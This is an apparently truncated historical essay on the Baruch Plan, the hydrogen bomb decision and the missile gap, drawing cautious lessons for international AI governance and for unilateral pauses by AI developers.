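Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned of the bomb project when he reached England. He expected an arms race after the war and wanted the Western allies to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start negotiating while they were all still fighting Germany. He put this to Churchill in May 1944 and to Roosevelt in August. In *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950), he quoted his memorandum of July 1944, which warned that without an agreement "any temporary advantage, however great, may be outweighed by a perpetual menace". In a second memorandum, of March 1945, he wrote that every major industrial or military enterprise would have to be open to international control. He said little about how to achieve this, and nothing definite about who would own the uranium or what would happen to existing bombs.

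Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt believing he had made an impression. A few weeks later, Roosevelt and Churchill rejected telling the world about the project and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities (*The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, 1944). Soviet spies had already reported the project, so telling Stalin would have revealed less than the two leaders supposed, though nobody can know whether it would have earned any trust.

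That same month Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, advised that the lead would last no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They recommended sharing the science, but not the manufacturing details, under a system of international inspection. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that in November 1945 Bush proposed doing this in stages. Countries would first exchange scientific information, then open their facilities to inspectors, and finally the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. In December Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the American government needed a plan to put before it.

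Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, chaired the committee responsible, which passed the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company, chaired the group, and Robert Oppenheimer supplied most of the physics. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), the consultants say they at first expected only to list alternatives, but agreed on the essentials of a plan after a month of close study.

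The consultants thought inspection alone would fail. If every country ran its own reactors and only promised not to make bombs, inspectors would have to work out what each plant was really for. The consultants proposed instead that an Atomic Development Authority should own all uranium and thorium mines and run every dangerous plant itself. Anyone else who ran such a plant would be breaking the rules, whatever their purpose. Countries could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the consultants wrongly believed could not be turned into bombs.

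The Authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no single power would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed. Bernard Baruch, who presented the final American plan, estimated that a country that seized one of these plants could have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Starting from nothing would take several years. A collapse would therefore have left several powers about a year from a bomb, rather than one power with a long lead. This was fairer to the Soviet Union but gave everyone less warning.

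The Authority would take control in stages, first of raw materials, then of industrial plants and finally of explosives. The United States would disclose information in a similar order. Acheson's committee put the design of the bomb last, and estimated that the first disclosures might shorten another country's five-year programme by as much as a year. It said the government would have to decide, in light of world events, when the United States would stop making bombs.

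### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report and rewrote parts of it. He let private companies keep the mining and refining, asked for an early survey of the world's uranium, and put far more weight on punishment. In his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. The UN Charter allowed each of the five great powers to veto action by the Security Council, and Baruch wanted to remove that veto for atomic violations.

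Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a convention to ban the production and use of atomic weapons, which only the United States then had. Countries would have three months to destroy their existing bombs and six months to pass laws punishing violators, according to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report of the time from the National Library of New Zealand.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
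|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Authority owns mines, refineries and all dangerous plants | Authority owns or manages dangerous plants; private firms can mine and refine | States keep their own |
| Inspection | Authority inspects the safer plants that states run | Similar, with an early survey of uranium | A UN committee watches over the agreement |
| Sanctions | Relies on openness and on spreading the plants among countries | Swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack | National laws, with Security Council action |
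| Veto | No change | None on atomic violations | Stays |
| American bombs | Given up at the last stage, with no date | Given up once control is working | Destroyed within three months |

The United States would give up its bombs only when the system of control was in operation. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first and would discuss how to enforce the ban afterwards, according to OSTI's *international control*, a US Department of Energy history. In July, Gromyko told a private meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reports.

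Much of the public argument was about the veto, which mattered less than the order of steps. Henry Wallace, the US secretary of commerce, pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, no veto could stop the others from doing whatever they thought necessary, including going to war. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann agreed. But Baruch had little room to back down, because he had told the American public so often that removing the veto was essential.

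On 30 December the Commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to adopt a report containing Baruch's proposals. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union still had its veto, and the plan went no further.

### What the Soviet Union would have risked by accepting

Suppose the Soviet Union had accepted the plan at the end of 1946 and the handover was to take three years, a length used here only as an illustration because the Americans never set one. Soviet scientists had by then been working on their crash programme for 16 months and needed another 32 to test a bomb. Control would have begun with raw materials, which would almost immediately have stopped a programme that was short of uranium but left the existing American bombs in place.

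| | Soviet Union refuses | Accepts, and the deal holds | Accepts, and the deal collapses at the end of 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1946 | 32 months from a bomb | Stops work | Stops work |
| August 1949 | Tests its first bomb | Has no bomb, while the US still has its own | Has no bomb, while the US still has its own |
| End of 1949 | Both countries have bombs | Neither has bombs | Only the US has bombs |
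| August 1952 | Both countries have bombs | Neither has bombs | Soviet Union tests its first bomb |

In the last column, the Soviet bomb arrives three years late because each year of the handover delays it by a year. The United States loses very little when the plan collapses. It would also have learned where the Soviet mines and plants were, information an air force would want before attacking them. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could take part in the early stages, collect the information and leave. Wallace told Truman much the same in July 1946. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that under the plan it would have to show both before the Americans decided whether to go on playing.

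A shorter handover would have reduced this risk. If it had lasted six months and then collapsed, the Soviet test would have been delayed only until early 1950. But a shorter handover would have required the Americans to give up their bombs before they knew whether inspection worked. The order of steps the Soviets proposed was even worse for the Americans. They would have destroyed their bombs by the spring of 1947, and if the Soviet Union had cheated, it could have had the world's only bomb in August 1949. The United States could have rebuilt its own bombs fairly quickly, but it would first have had to discover the cheating.

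Zaidi and Dafoe also argue that no schedule could have made inspection safe for both sides. Inspectors with enough access to rule out a secret Soviet programme would also have had enough to find targets for a preventive attack, and Stalin opposed letting foreign missions into the Soviet Union at all.

### Competing explanations of the failure

Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan's failure was overdetermined, meaning that it had more causes than were needed to produce it. One way to weigh the causes is to ask, for each one, whether the United States and the Soviet Union would have agreed without it.

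Stalin's determination to have a bomb is the hardest obstacle to remove. He had ordered the crash programme ten months before Baruch spoke, and he does not seem to have feared an arms race. If he preferred both countries having the bomb to neither having it, no schedule would have satisfied him. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from his archive that show he approved permanent international inspection in principle in November 1946. But he did so after a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation complained that its position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification, and the cables do not show that he expected or wanted an agreement. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. But Gromyko also put some of the blame on the United States, adding that Stalin knew Truman would not give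 up the American bombs.

Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, an American policy institute, emphasise the American terms. According to Hatz's summary, their 2025 study, *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance*, concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. There were good grounds for this view. Baruch's team would accept only a deal that required no substantial American compromise, and many officials wanted to keep the bomb because the army had shrunk too far to defend Europe without it. By mid-1946 the administration had lost hope of a deal and, like the Soviet Union, was negotiating mainly for propaganda. But Baruch's changes were not solely to blame, because the friendlier Acheson–Lilienthal version also had the United States give up its bombs last.

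Secrecy was harmful partly because it misled the Americans about their lead. They knew little about the Soviet programme, and many assumed that it lacked the necessary industry and uranium. One American war plan assumed that the US monopoly on the bomb would probably last until 1956. Officials who expected it to last ten more years had much less reason to bargain than if they had expected three. The same overconfidence may also have helped to prevent a war. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed threatening to bomb Soviet atomic facilities unless the Soviet Union accepted the Baruch Plan, and several generals favoured a preventive attack. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that better information about Soviet progress could have given advocates of such an attack the opportunity they needed.

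Domestic politics explains the plan's form. Truman chose Baruch to please Congress and soon regretted it. The scientists who might have examined the proposals more closely spent much of 1946 fighting to keep the army from running the American atomic programme. The growing quarrel with the Soviet Union over Poland, Germany and Iran made agreement harder and turned many Americans against any deal. With a better negotiator and a calmer year, the United States might have made a more generous offer, but Stalin's atomic programme had begun before Baruch's appointment and the disputes of 1946.

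Historians know far more about American decisions than Soviet ones, but it seems likely that Stalin's resolve and the order of steps would each have been enough to block an agreement, and that the other causes mostly made a poor chance worse. Zaidi and Dafoe can imagine success only in very different circumstances, such as if Stalin had died in 1945 or if the two countries had been equal in both atomic and conventional forces.

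### The treaty that states did sign

The two superpowers were closer to equal by 1968, when governments began to sign the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The treaty allows the five states that had already tested nuclear weapons to keep them, while the other members promise not to acquire any and accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other, because both then gained more from stopping other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons than from trying to get ahead of each other.

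By the time of the NPT both superpowers were vulnerable, but the treaty also required much less of them than the 1946 plan. They gave up no weapons when it took effect and did not have to let inspectors search for secret programmes. A similar treaty in 1946 would have put the Soviet Union among the countries without a bomb, so it could hardly have come before the Soviet test of 1949. It is harder to tell whether it also had to wait until both sides were vulnerable, because by 1964 Britain, France and China had tested bombs too, which gave the superpowers another reason to act.

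The NPT also differed from the 1946 plan in its aim, which was to limit how many countries had bomb programmes rather than to end them. In RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich observes that states adopted the controls they could agree on, not the most foolproof ones available.

### Reviving the idea for AI

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) includes the 1946 idea among four arrangements that might govern military uses of very advanced AI. The others are a version of the NPT with added rules on use, close monitoring of every country's AI development, and dominance by whoever gets furthest ahead. In the arrangement called International Monopoly, a single organisation would control the most advanced AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect this to need less intrusive monitoring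 than a system in which every country runs its own projects under agreed limits, though countries might lose some sovereignty. The consultants of 1946 reasoned in much the same way about reactors. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too early to tell whether a monopoly is the best of the four.

The most serious objection, given the timeline above, is that countries that are behind would have to stop their own work during the handover and trust the leader to finish it, when the leader could walk away. Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves find no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The best reply is that the risk depends on the size of the lead. A freeze in 1946 would have preserved a gap of 32 months. If AI rivals were nearly level when they agreed, a freeze would preserve a much smaller gap, and they would be closer to the equality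 that Zaidi and Dafoe thought might have saved the original plan. But this helps only the countries near the front, and the rest would still be giving up the chance to catch up.

Another objection is that AI is harder to bring under a monopoly's control. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, whereas the strategic value of AI rises by degrees. There may therefore be no natural line between work reserved for the monopoly and work open to everyone. Emery-Xu and colleagues reply in part that AI needs large amounts of compute (the chips and computing power used to train and run models), and that the chip supply chain has several bottlenecks. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, likewise thinks nuclear-style control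 may suit AI only if AI is very dangerous, expensive to acquire and dependent on physical assets that can be monitored. Chips are a weaker bottleneck than uranium, though, because they give off no radiation for inspectors to detect, and because others can copy a released model without training it again.

Boudreaux and colleagues draw a more cautious conclusion from 1946. They argue that rivals will not regard a plan as fair if it locks in one country's advantage, and that a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like. But such a balance may never come. Zaidi and Dafoe note that additional nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of striking back, and they see no obvious point at which further advances in AI would also add little. Boudreaux and colleagues could answer that an early agreement is no use if the countries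 that matter refuse to sign it, as happened in 1946.

Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) applies the history of the 1946 plan to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be much more feasible than one powerful monopoly. The IAEA is the obvious model for partial enforcement, but it began work only in 1957, when three countries already had the bomb. It did not stop the superpowers' arms race, though its defenders can fairly say that partial controls were never meant to do that.

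ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* blames the plan's failure on governments' reluctance to give up sovereignty. It regards this sacrifice as largely symbolic in arms control, and wants AI agreements to make it politically easier. That would help with governments worried mainly about appearances. But the 1946 plan asked the Soviet Union for a real sacrifice, which was to stop work on a bomb and reveal its uranium to a country that would keep its own bombs for years.

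## The hydrogen bomb: would restraint by one side have been matched?

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, some American scientists and officials wanted to respond by building a much more powerful weapon. A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei, and needs a fission bomb to start it. Physicists had discussed the idea since 1942 and called it the Super. They expected it to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing bombs, but nobody knew how to make one work. The American government debated for four months, mostly in secret, whether to try. The United States was still well ahead in atomic bombs, so the debate was partly about whether the leader in an arms race could safely hold back.

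### The advisers who said no

The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the American programme, put the question to its scientific advisers. Eight of them met in Washington on the last weekend of October, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer. The General Advisory Committee (1949) reported that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, but all eight opposed an all-out programme. They did not object to more atomic bombs, and the same report recommended producing more fissile material and developing atomic weapons for the battlefield.

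Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, wanted the United States to renounce the Super whatever anyone else did. They thought it might become "a weapon of genocide", and they hoped to limit war by setting an example. They argued that if the Soviet Union built and used one anyway, the large American stock of atomic bombs would be about as effective for reprisals as a Super. They also doubted that an American programme would deter a Soviet one.

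The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", yet they made the more cautious proposal that the United States invite all nations to pledge not to develop it. They wrote that even without inspectors, other countries could probably detect a violator's test with existing instruments.

Oppenheimer expressed the hope of setting an example very strongly in private. Galison and Bernstein (1989), in *In Any Light*, recount that he told the physicist Luis Alvarez at lunch that weekend that the Soviets would build the bomb if the Americans did, but not otherwise. He seems never to have given good grounds for this prediction. But the majority's argument about reprisals did not depend on it, because there the majority assumed that the Soviet Union had gone ahead.

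Galison and Bernstein point out a different weakness in Fermi and Rabi's position. A conditional pledge implied that the United States would need the Super if the Soviet Union had one, but the two physicists did not explain why, and they had also written that atomic bombs were enough for retaliation. The committee's critics also complained that Oppenheimer, Conant and Fermi had all supported slower work on the Super since 1947 and turned against it only when others wanted to speed it up.

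### "Can the Russians do it?"

Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, had called for a "quantum jump" on 5 October. The physicists Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Alvarez also campaigned for the hydrogen bomb, with help from Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy. Teller had written to Fermi in 1945 that if the weapon was possible, "it is out of our powers to prevent it", and that Americans could only delay it by some years. Strauss told President Truman that "a government of atheists" would hardly give up the weapon on moral grounds. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, said it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the bomb if the United States did not.

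McMahon saw no ethical difference between one Super that scorched 1,000 square miles and 143 atomic bombs that destroyed the same area. This was a good reply to the moral argument that the Super belonged in a category of its own. But it also supported the case against building the Super, because a country that could build several hundred atomic bombs would already have much of what the Super offered.

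The commissioners voted three to two against the programme on 9 November. Truman then asked for advice from Dean Acheson, now secretary of state, Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense, and David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman. On 31 January 1950 they met with him for seven minutes and recommended going ahead. McGeorge Bundy, who had been President Kennedy's national security adviser, described the meeting in a 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books. By an account that probably came from Acheson, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" Everyone nodded, and Truman said that in that case there was no choice.

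Truman had asked only what the Soviet Union was capable of, so he did not learn whether it would stop if the United States did, or how much harm would follow if it did not. Secrecy made that harm especially hard to judge. George Kennan, head of policy planning at the State Department, never knew how many atomic bombs the United States had, although the case for waiting rested on their number. Bundy thought Truman chose correctly between the two choices he was offered. But nobody had given him the option of proposing a mutual test ban along the lines Fermi and Rabi had suggested.

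### The proposal to postpone the first test

Truman had committed the country to a design that did not work. *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) draws on a secret history that the physicist Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos during the war, wrote in 1952. Within months of Truman's order, new calculations showed that the existing plan was hopeless, and Bethe thought the laboratory could have done them earlier. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable approach only in early 1951. By 1952 the laboratory was preparing for a November test in the Pacific.

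Vannevar Bush thought the last chance to prevent the weapon was before this test. He served on a panel, chaired by Oppenheimer, that advised the State Department on disarmament, according to the department's *Memorandum for the Files* (1952). Bush urged Acheson to postpone the test and seek an agreement that neither side would carry one out.

Such a ban would have avoided the quarrel over inspection that helped to defeat the 1946 plan. The advisers had said in 1949 that nobody could be confident of a design without a full test, and American instruments had detected the first Soviet atomic explosion from outside Soviet territory. Each side could therefore have detected the other's tests from a distance. A country could have continued its calculations in secret, but everyone would have known as soon as it tested. York (1975), in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, notes that it usually takes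 several years to go from a successful prototype to a large number of weapons. The other side would have had that time to respond.

A ban would still have been difficult to draft. The Americans had already tested two devices that involved small fusion reactions in 1951, so negotiators would have needed to agree on a limit and how to measure it. A ban would also have left the United States with an untested design that the Soviet Union did not have. This was similar to the unfairness of 1946 but milder, since neither country would have had to destroy weapons or reveal its factories.

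The panel's witnesses disagreed about how the Soviet Union would react. Bundy was the panel's secretary, and the minutes he enclosed in *Letter to Mr. Allen W. Dulles from McGeorge Bundy* (1952) record the witnesses' views but not their names. A specialist on the Soviet Union saw no reason to delay, because he was sure that Moscow would develop such weapons anyway. A scientist thought that an American success would greatly stimulate Soviet work. Without it, the scientist thought, the Soviet Union would not necessarily go ahead, because the hydrogen bomb might be more an instrument of horror than a weapon for winning wars.

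Acheson would not change the plan, and nobody asked Truman to delay the test for the sake of a ban. On 1 November 1952 the Americans set off an explosion equivalent to 10 million tons (10 megatons) of TNT, several hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

### Five countries in sixteen years

Every country that had tested an atomic bomb by 1964 had tested a hydrogen bomb by 1968.

| | First atomic bomb | First hydrogen bomb | Interval |
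|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 1952 | 7 years |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 1953 or 1955 | 4 or 6 years |
| Britain | 1952 | 1957 | 5 years |
| China | 1964 | 1967 | Under 3 years |
| France | 1960 | 1968 | Over 8 years |

The date of the first Soviet hydrogen bomb depends on what counts as one. In August 1953 the Soviet Union exploded a device equivalent to about 400,000 tons of TNT. According to the Nuclear Museum, an American panel led by Bethe studied the debris and concluded that fusion had supplied no more than a fifth of its power. The design could not be enlarged to the megaton range, and the Soviet Union first exploded a bomb of that size in November 1955. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) calls the American habit of denying that the 1953 device was a "true" hydrogen bomb "a curious reflex", with national as well as technical origins.

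The American lead was nine months if measured to the Soviet test of 1953, and three years if measured to that of 1955. Both figures count from the test of the first American device, which weighed over 50 tons and was an experiment, not a weapon. Wellerstein (2012), in *What If Truman Hadn't Ordered the H-bomb Crash Program?*, dates the first American tests of deliverable multi-megaton bombs to March 1954, which makes the lead in usable weapons of that size about 20 months. Bombers could carry the smaller Soviet device of 1953, but in November 1952 the Americans had also tested a more powerful fission bomb, with a yield equivalent to 500,000 tons of TNT.

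It is also unclear how independent the Soviet programme was. Spies had helped it greatly with the atomic bomb, but their information on the Super was probably worse than useless. Klaus Fuchs attended a secret conference on it in April 1946, but by the end of 1950 Bethe's colleagues had found every important point of the 1946 plan to be wrong. Hirsch and Mathews suggest a different source, the fallout from the American test of 1952, from which competent scientists could have worked out the essential idea. Bethe told them he would expect the Soviets to need about three years to analyse the debris and build a bomb. That timing fits their theory, but it would also fit an independent programme spurred on by news of the test. Soviet scientists later said that they had bungled the analysis. A 2008 book claimed that a spy at Los Alamos had passed on the successful idea, but historians called the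 case sketchy, according to Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008).

The evidence of leakage to Britain is firmer. Hirsch and Mathews found that the Americans gave British scientists debris from the Soviet test of 1955, and that the British learned the key idea from it.

Bethe wrote in 1952 that the American discovery "came about by a series of accidents" and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the Soviets had followed a similar course. Four more countries succeeded in the next sixteen years. Either the discovery was less accidental than Bethe thought, or knowing that a solution existed made it much easier to find. The French case suggests that this knowledge was not the whole explanation. Three countries had already shown that hydrogen bombs worked when France tested its first atomic bomb in 1960, yet France took longer to get from an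 atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb than the United States had. China, starting later, took less than three years. These intervals are only a rough guide, because they do not show when each country began serious work on fusion.

### Would Stalin's government have stopped?

Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who did most to develop the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, thought the Soviet Union would not have matched American restraint. He recalled in his memoirs that Stalin and the men around him already understood the weapon's potential. He believed that if the Americans had given it up, Soviet leaders would have seen this as either a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have continued developing the bomb in both cases.

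The chronology supports Sakharov's account, although he was a young scientist at the time, did not sit in on Stalin's decisions, and wrote decades later. York places the start of both countries' high-priority programmes at about the same time, in late 1949 or early 1950, after years of study. Bundy, in The New York Review of Books, found no sign that the Soviet government ever hesitated, and thought it might have decided before Truman did. Oppenheimer's prediction over lunch was almost certainly wrong. American restraint would probably not have ended a Soviet programme that began independently.

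Sakharov's judgement is less decisive against the proposals for a mutual ban. Such a ban would have offered the Soviet Union an American commitment not to test in return for its own, and Soviet scientists could have checked for themselves whether the Americans kept it. Neither government raised the idea with the other before the weapons existed. Stalin might well have refused, or accepted and cheated. But he died in March 1953, four months after the test that Bush had wanted to postpone. York thought that Eisenhower and Khrushchev might have handled the matter better, though he put the chance of success at much less than even.

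Restraint by one side may slow a rival even if the rival refuses to stop. The American test of 1952 proved that a far more powerful design was possible, and York thought that Soviet scientists would have taken some years longer without this proof. Sakharov's recollection is consistent with that, because it concerns what Soviet leaders wanted, not how quickly their physicists could have solved the problem.

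### What waiting would have cost

York had been the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, which Teller helped to found. York worked out what would have happened if the United States had followed its advisers while the Soviet Union carried on regardless. In his reconstruction, the Americans keep improving their atomic bombs and start an all-out programme for the Super only after the Soviet test of August 1953.

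The American programme took 33 months from Truman's decision to the first test. At that pace, a programme begun in August 1953 would have reached its first test in the spring of 1956. York expected somewhat faster progress, because computers had improved greatly and research on small fusion reactions would have continued, so he put the date between September 1955 and April 1956.

| | What happened | York's most probable alternative | York's worst plausible alternative |
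|---|---|---|---|
| First American multi-megaton test | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| First Soviet multi-megaton test | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |
| Result | US ahead by 3 years | US ahead by roughly 1 to 3 years | Between US ahead by 2 months and behind by 5 |

Strauss had drawn the opposite conclusion. He thought Truman's decision came "in the very nick of time", and that a country that waited for the Soviet test would not have had time to catch up. But he was counting from the Soviet test of 1953, of a bomb weaker than the largest American fission bomb, so it would not have put the Soviet Union ahead.

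Events could reasonably have gone worse than York's worst case, which assumes that the Americans would have found the answer on schedule. Wellerstein asks whether Teller and Ulam would have had their idea at all without the crash programme, and if Bethe was right about the accidents, a second attempt could have taken much longer. If it had taken the full five years that the advisers allowed in 1949, the first American test would have come in August 1958, nearly three years after the Soviet one.

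Even then, the United States would have had its atomic bombs. In 1955 it had 3,057 nuclear weapons to the Soviet Union's 200, along with long-range bombers and bases close to Soviet territory. Wellerstein doubts that American leaders would ever have thought this force too weak to deter an attack, even if only the Soviet Union had multi-megaton bombs. The advisers' majority was probably right on the military question, a conclusion that rests more on the size of the American arsenal than on York's dates.

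The political risk would have been greater. Bundy accepted York's technical argument but thought that no president could have escaped severe damage if the United States had held back and the Soviet Union had then appeared to break through. Critics were already accusing Truman's government of having "lost" China to the communists. A mutual ban might have protected the president somewhat, because a Soviet test would then have been a visible breach of a promise and not just proof that he had misjudged.

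### A pause by one AI developer

An AI company that considers pausing alone faces the same doubt about whether its rivals would stop. Its competitors have their own reasons for continuing, as the Soviet Union did, and some may suspect a trick or see a chance to get ahead. The company also has to persuade several competitors instead of one, and the technology can still be developed if only one of them continues. Without an agreement, the company should expect most of them to continue.

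York's reassuring conclusion about the risk of waiting does not apply to AI companies. The United States could wait safely because it already had thousands of weapons that could do most of the same job, a Soviet test would have given it warning, and a tested design takes years to become an arsenal. An AI company has no such reserve. Its customers can move to a competitor's better model within days, and a competitor can train one without producing anything like fallout for others to detect. How much a company would lose by pausing therefore depends on the length of the pause, the size of its lead, and whether it can see what its rivals are doing.

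York's point about slowing a rival may apply in part to AI. If competitors learn what is possible from the leader's released models, holding a model back withholds that evidence from them. This would slow them only a little if they are already close to the same result, or if the news gets out anyway.

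## Long-range missiles: misjudged rivals, satellites and the first arms limits

In the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union each developed an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead from one country to the other in about half an hour. Hydrogen bombs made ICBMs more attractive, because a very large explosion could make up for poor aim. Both countries had learned from captured German V-2 rockets and the engineers who built them, but by the mid-1950s their programmes were largely separate.

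The Soviet Union put most of its effort into one very large rocket, the R-7, from Sergei Korolev's design bureau. The United States paid for several missiles at once. The Air Force gave top priority to Atlas in 1954, and a year later it hired different contractors to build Titan, partly in case Atlas failed. In 1958 it added Minuteman, which burned solid fuel and needed far less preparation before launch. The Navy developed Polaris for submarines, while the Army and the Air Force built competing medium-range missiles, Jupiter and Thor. All six American missiles entered service. As in the Manhattan Project, the government funded parallel work to save time and guard against failure, though rivalry among the armed services also added to the number of missiles.

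The Soviet R-7 made its first successful long-range flight in August 1957, about 15 months before the American Atlas flew its full range in November 1958. On 4 October 1957 an R-7 put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit, which alarmed the American public.

### The missile gap

A month after Sputnik, a panel of experts gave President Eisenhower the Gaither Report, which warned that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground. The bombers were then the main American means of retaliation. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at RAND, later recalled that secret forecasts in the summer of 1958 put the Soviet force at several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, and thousands later in the decade. People called the expected Soviet advantage the "missile gap". The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles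 "like sausages".

American intelligence agencies had little evidence either way. U-2 spy planes had photographed only parts of the Soviet Union, and the flights ended when Soviet forces shot one down in May 1960. In a secret estimate that August, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965* (published by the Office of the Historian), the agencies admitted that they had no direct evidence of the rate of missile production and could not positively identify any operational launch site outside the test range. They based their forecasts on what they knew of Soviet strategy and industry, and the forecasts differed widely. The Air Force, which would operate the American ICBMs, forecast the most Soviet launchers, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, forecast the fewest.

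In the same month, the United States recovered the first film from a Corona spy satellite. By September 1961 the agencies had made what they called a "sharp downward revision", according to the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*.

| Date and source of estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 | Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
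| February 1960, joint estimate | 140–200 | – |
| August 1960, Air Force | – | 700 |
| August 1960, CIA director | – | 400 |
| August 1960, Army and Navy | – | 200 |
| September 1961, most agencies | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| September 1961, Air Force | About 50 | About 250 |

The forecast for 1961 was about 6 to 20 times too high. The United States had about 40 ICBMs by then, so the gap was in its favour.

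The agencies were confident in the new figure because they now had good coverage of more than half of the areas where missiles were most likely to be. The Soviet launch complexes then under construction had about eight launchers each, so 140 launchers would have needed about 18 complexes, and analysts searching half of the likely areas should have found about nine. They had found five confirmed or possible complexes, and thought that perhaps only one was operational.

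### Was the United States racing alone?

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk, argued in 2022 that Americans had twice rushed to beat a rival who was not rushing, first to the atomic bomb, for fear of a German one, and then to ICBMs. Belfield argues that both times, gifted and well-meaning experts pushed for a crash programme that mainly made a dangerous technology arrive earlier. Belfield guesses that the missile scare brought ICBMs forward by about five years.

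Belfield fears that people worried about AI safety could make the same mistake, by supporting a huge American project to beat a Chinese one that does not exist. He says they should first make sure they are in a race, and suggests looking for leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing, large new concentrations of chips and unusual government spending. He also warns that secrecy can keep a false belief from being corrected. Analysts at RAND trusted the missile forecasts partly because they were secret, and the government then placed even tighter restrictions on the estimate that refuted them.

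The belief was arguably reasonable at the time, because the Soviet Union had flown an ICBM first and could have built many more than it did. In an internal paper, *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), the CIA admitted that its estimates had contributed to the scare but blamed the Soviet successes that began in the summer of 1957. The CIA was defending its own record, but those successes are undisputed.

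This defence works better for 1957 than for 1960. In April 1960 a working group led by an Army officer reported that the test range was the only operational Soviet ICBM site. In August, Army intelligence complained that the other agencies were dismissing such negative findings as insufficient, and that this led to "unrealistic over-estimation". The Army had its own interests, but its forecast was more accurate than the Air Force's.

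Another reply is that the Soviet Union did eventually build the missiles. Belfield says that Soviet leaders decided against a build-up in 1958, but American analysts concluded in 1961 that they had decided only to skip mass deployment of the R-7, which was too cumbersome, and to press on with a better missile. The Soviet Union had about 900 ICBM launchers by 1968, according to the Nixon Foundation's *A Glimpse of Nixon's Strategic Arms Concerns* (2016), and more than 1,600 by 1972. Belfield could answer that the Soviet Union was responding to the American build-up, and the analysts of 1961 did expect American missiles to influence Soviet plans. The evidence cannot show how many missiles the Soviet Union would have built otherwise.

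The Americans were therefore wrong mainly about timing, but the mistake was still expensive. They deployed Atlas and the first model of Titan in a hurry and had retired both by 1965. Better information might have saved them much of that effort, but they would probably still have needed something like Minuteman. It might not have slowed them down either, since they learned the truth in 1961 and still went on to build 1,054 ICBMs.

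Belfield's advice to check first is also harder to follow than it seems. Nobody could check properly until nearly three years after Sputnik. Meanwhile, the Air Force began keeping some bombers ready to take off within 15 minutes, a precaution that made sense however many missiles the Soviet Union had. An AI developer unsure about its rivals could likewise start with measures it would want anyway, such as better protection against theft.

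### Three inspections or seven

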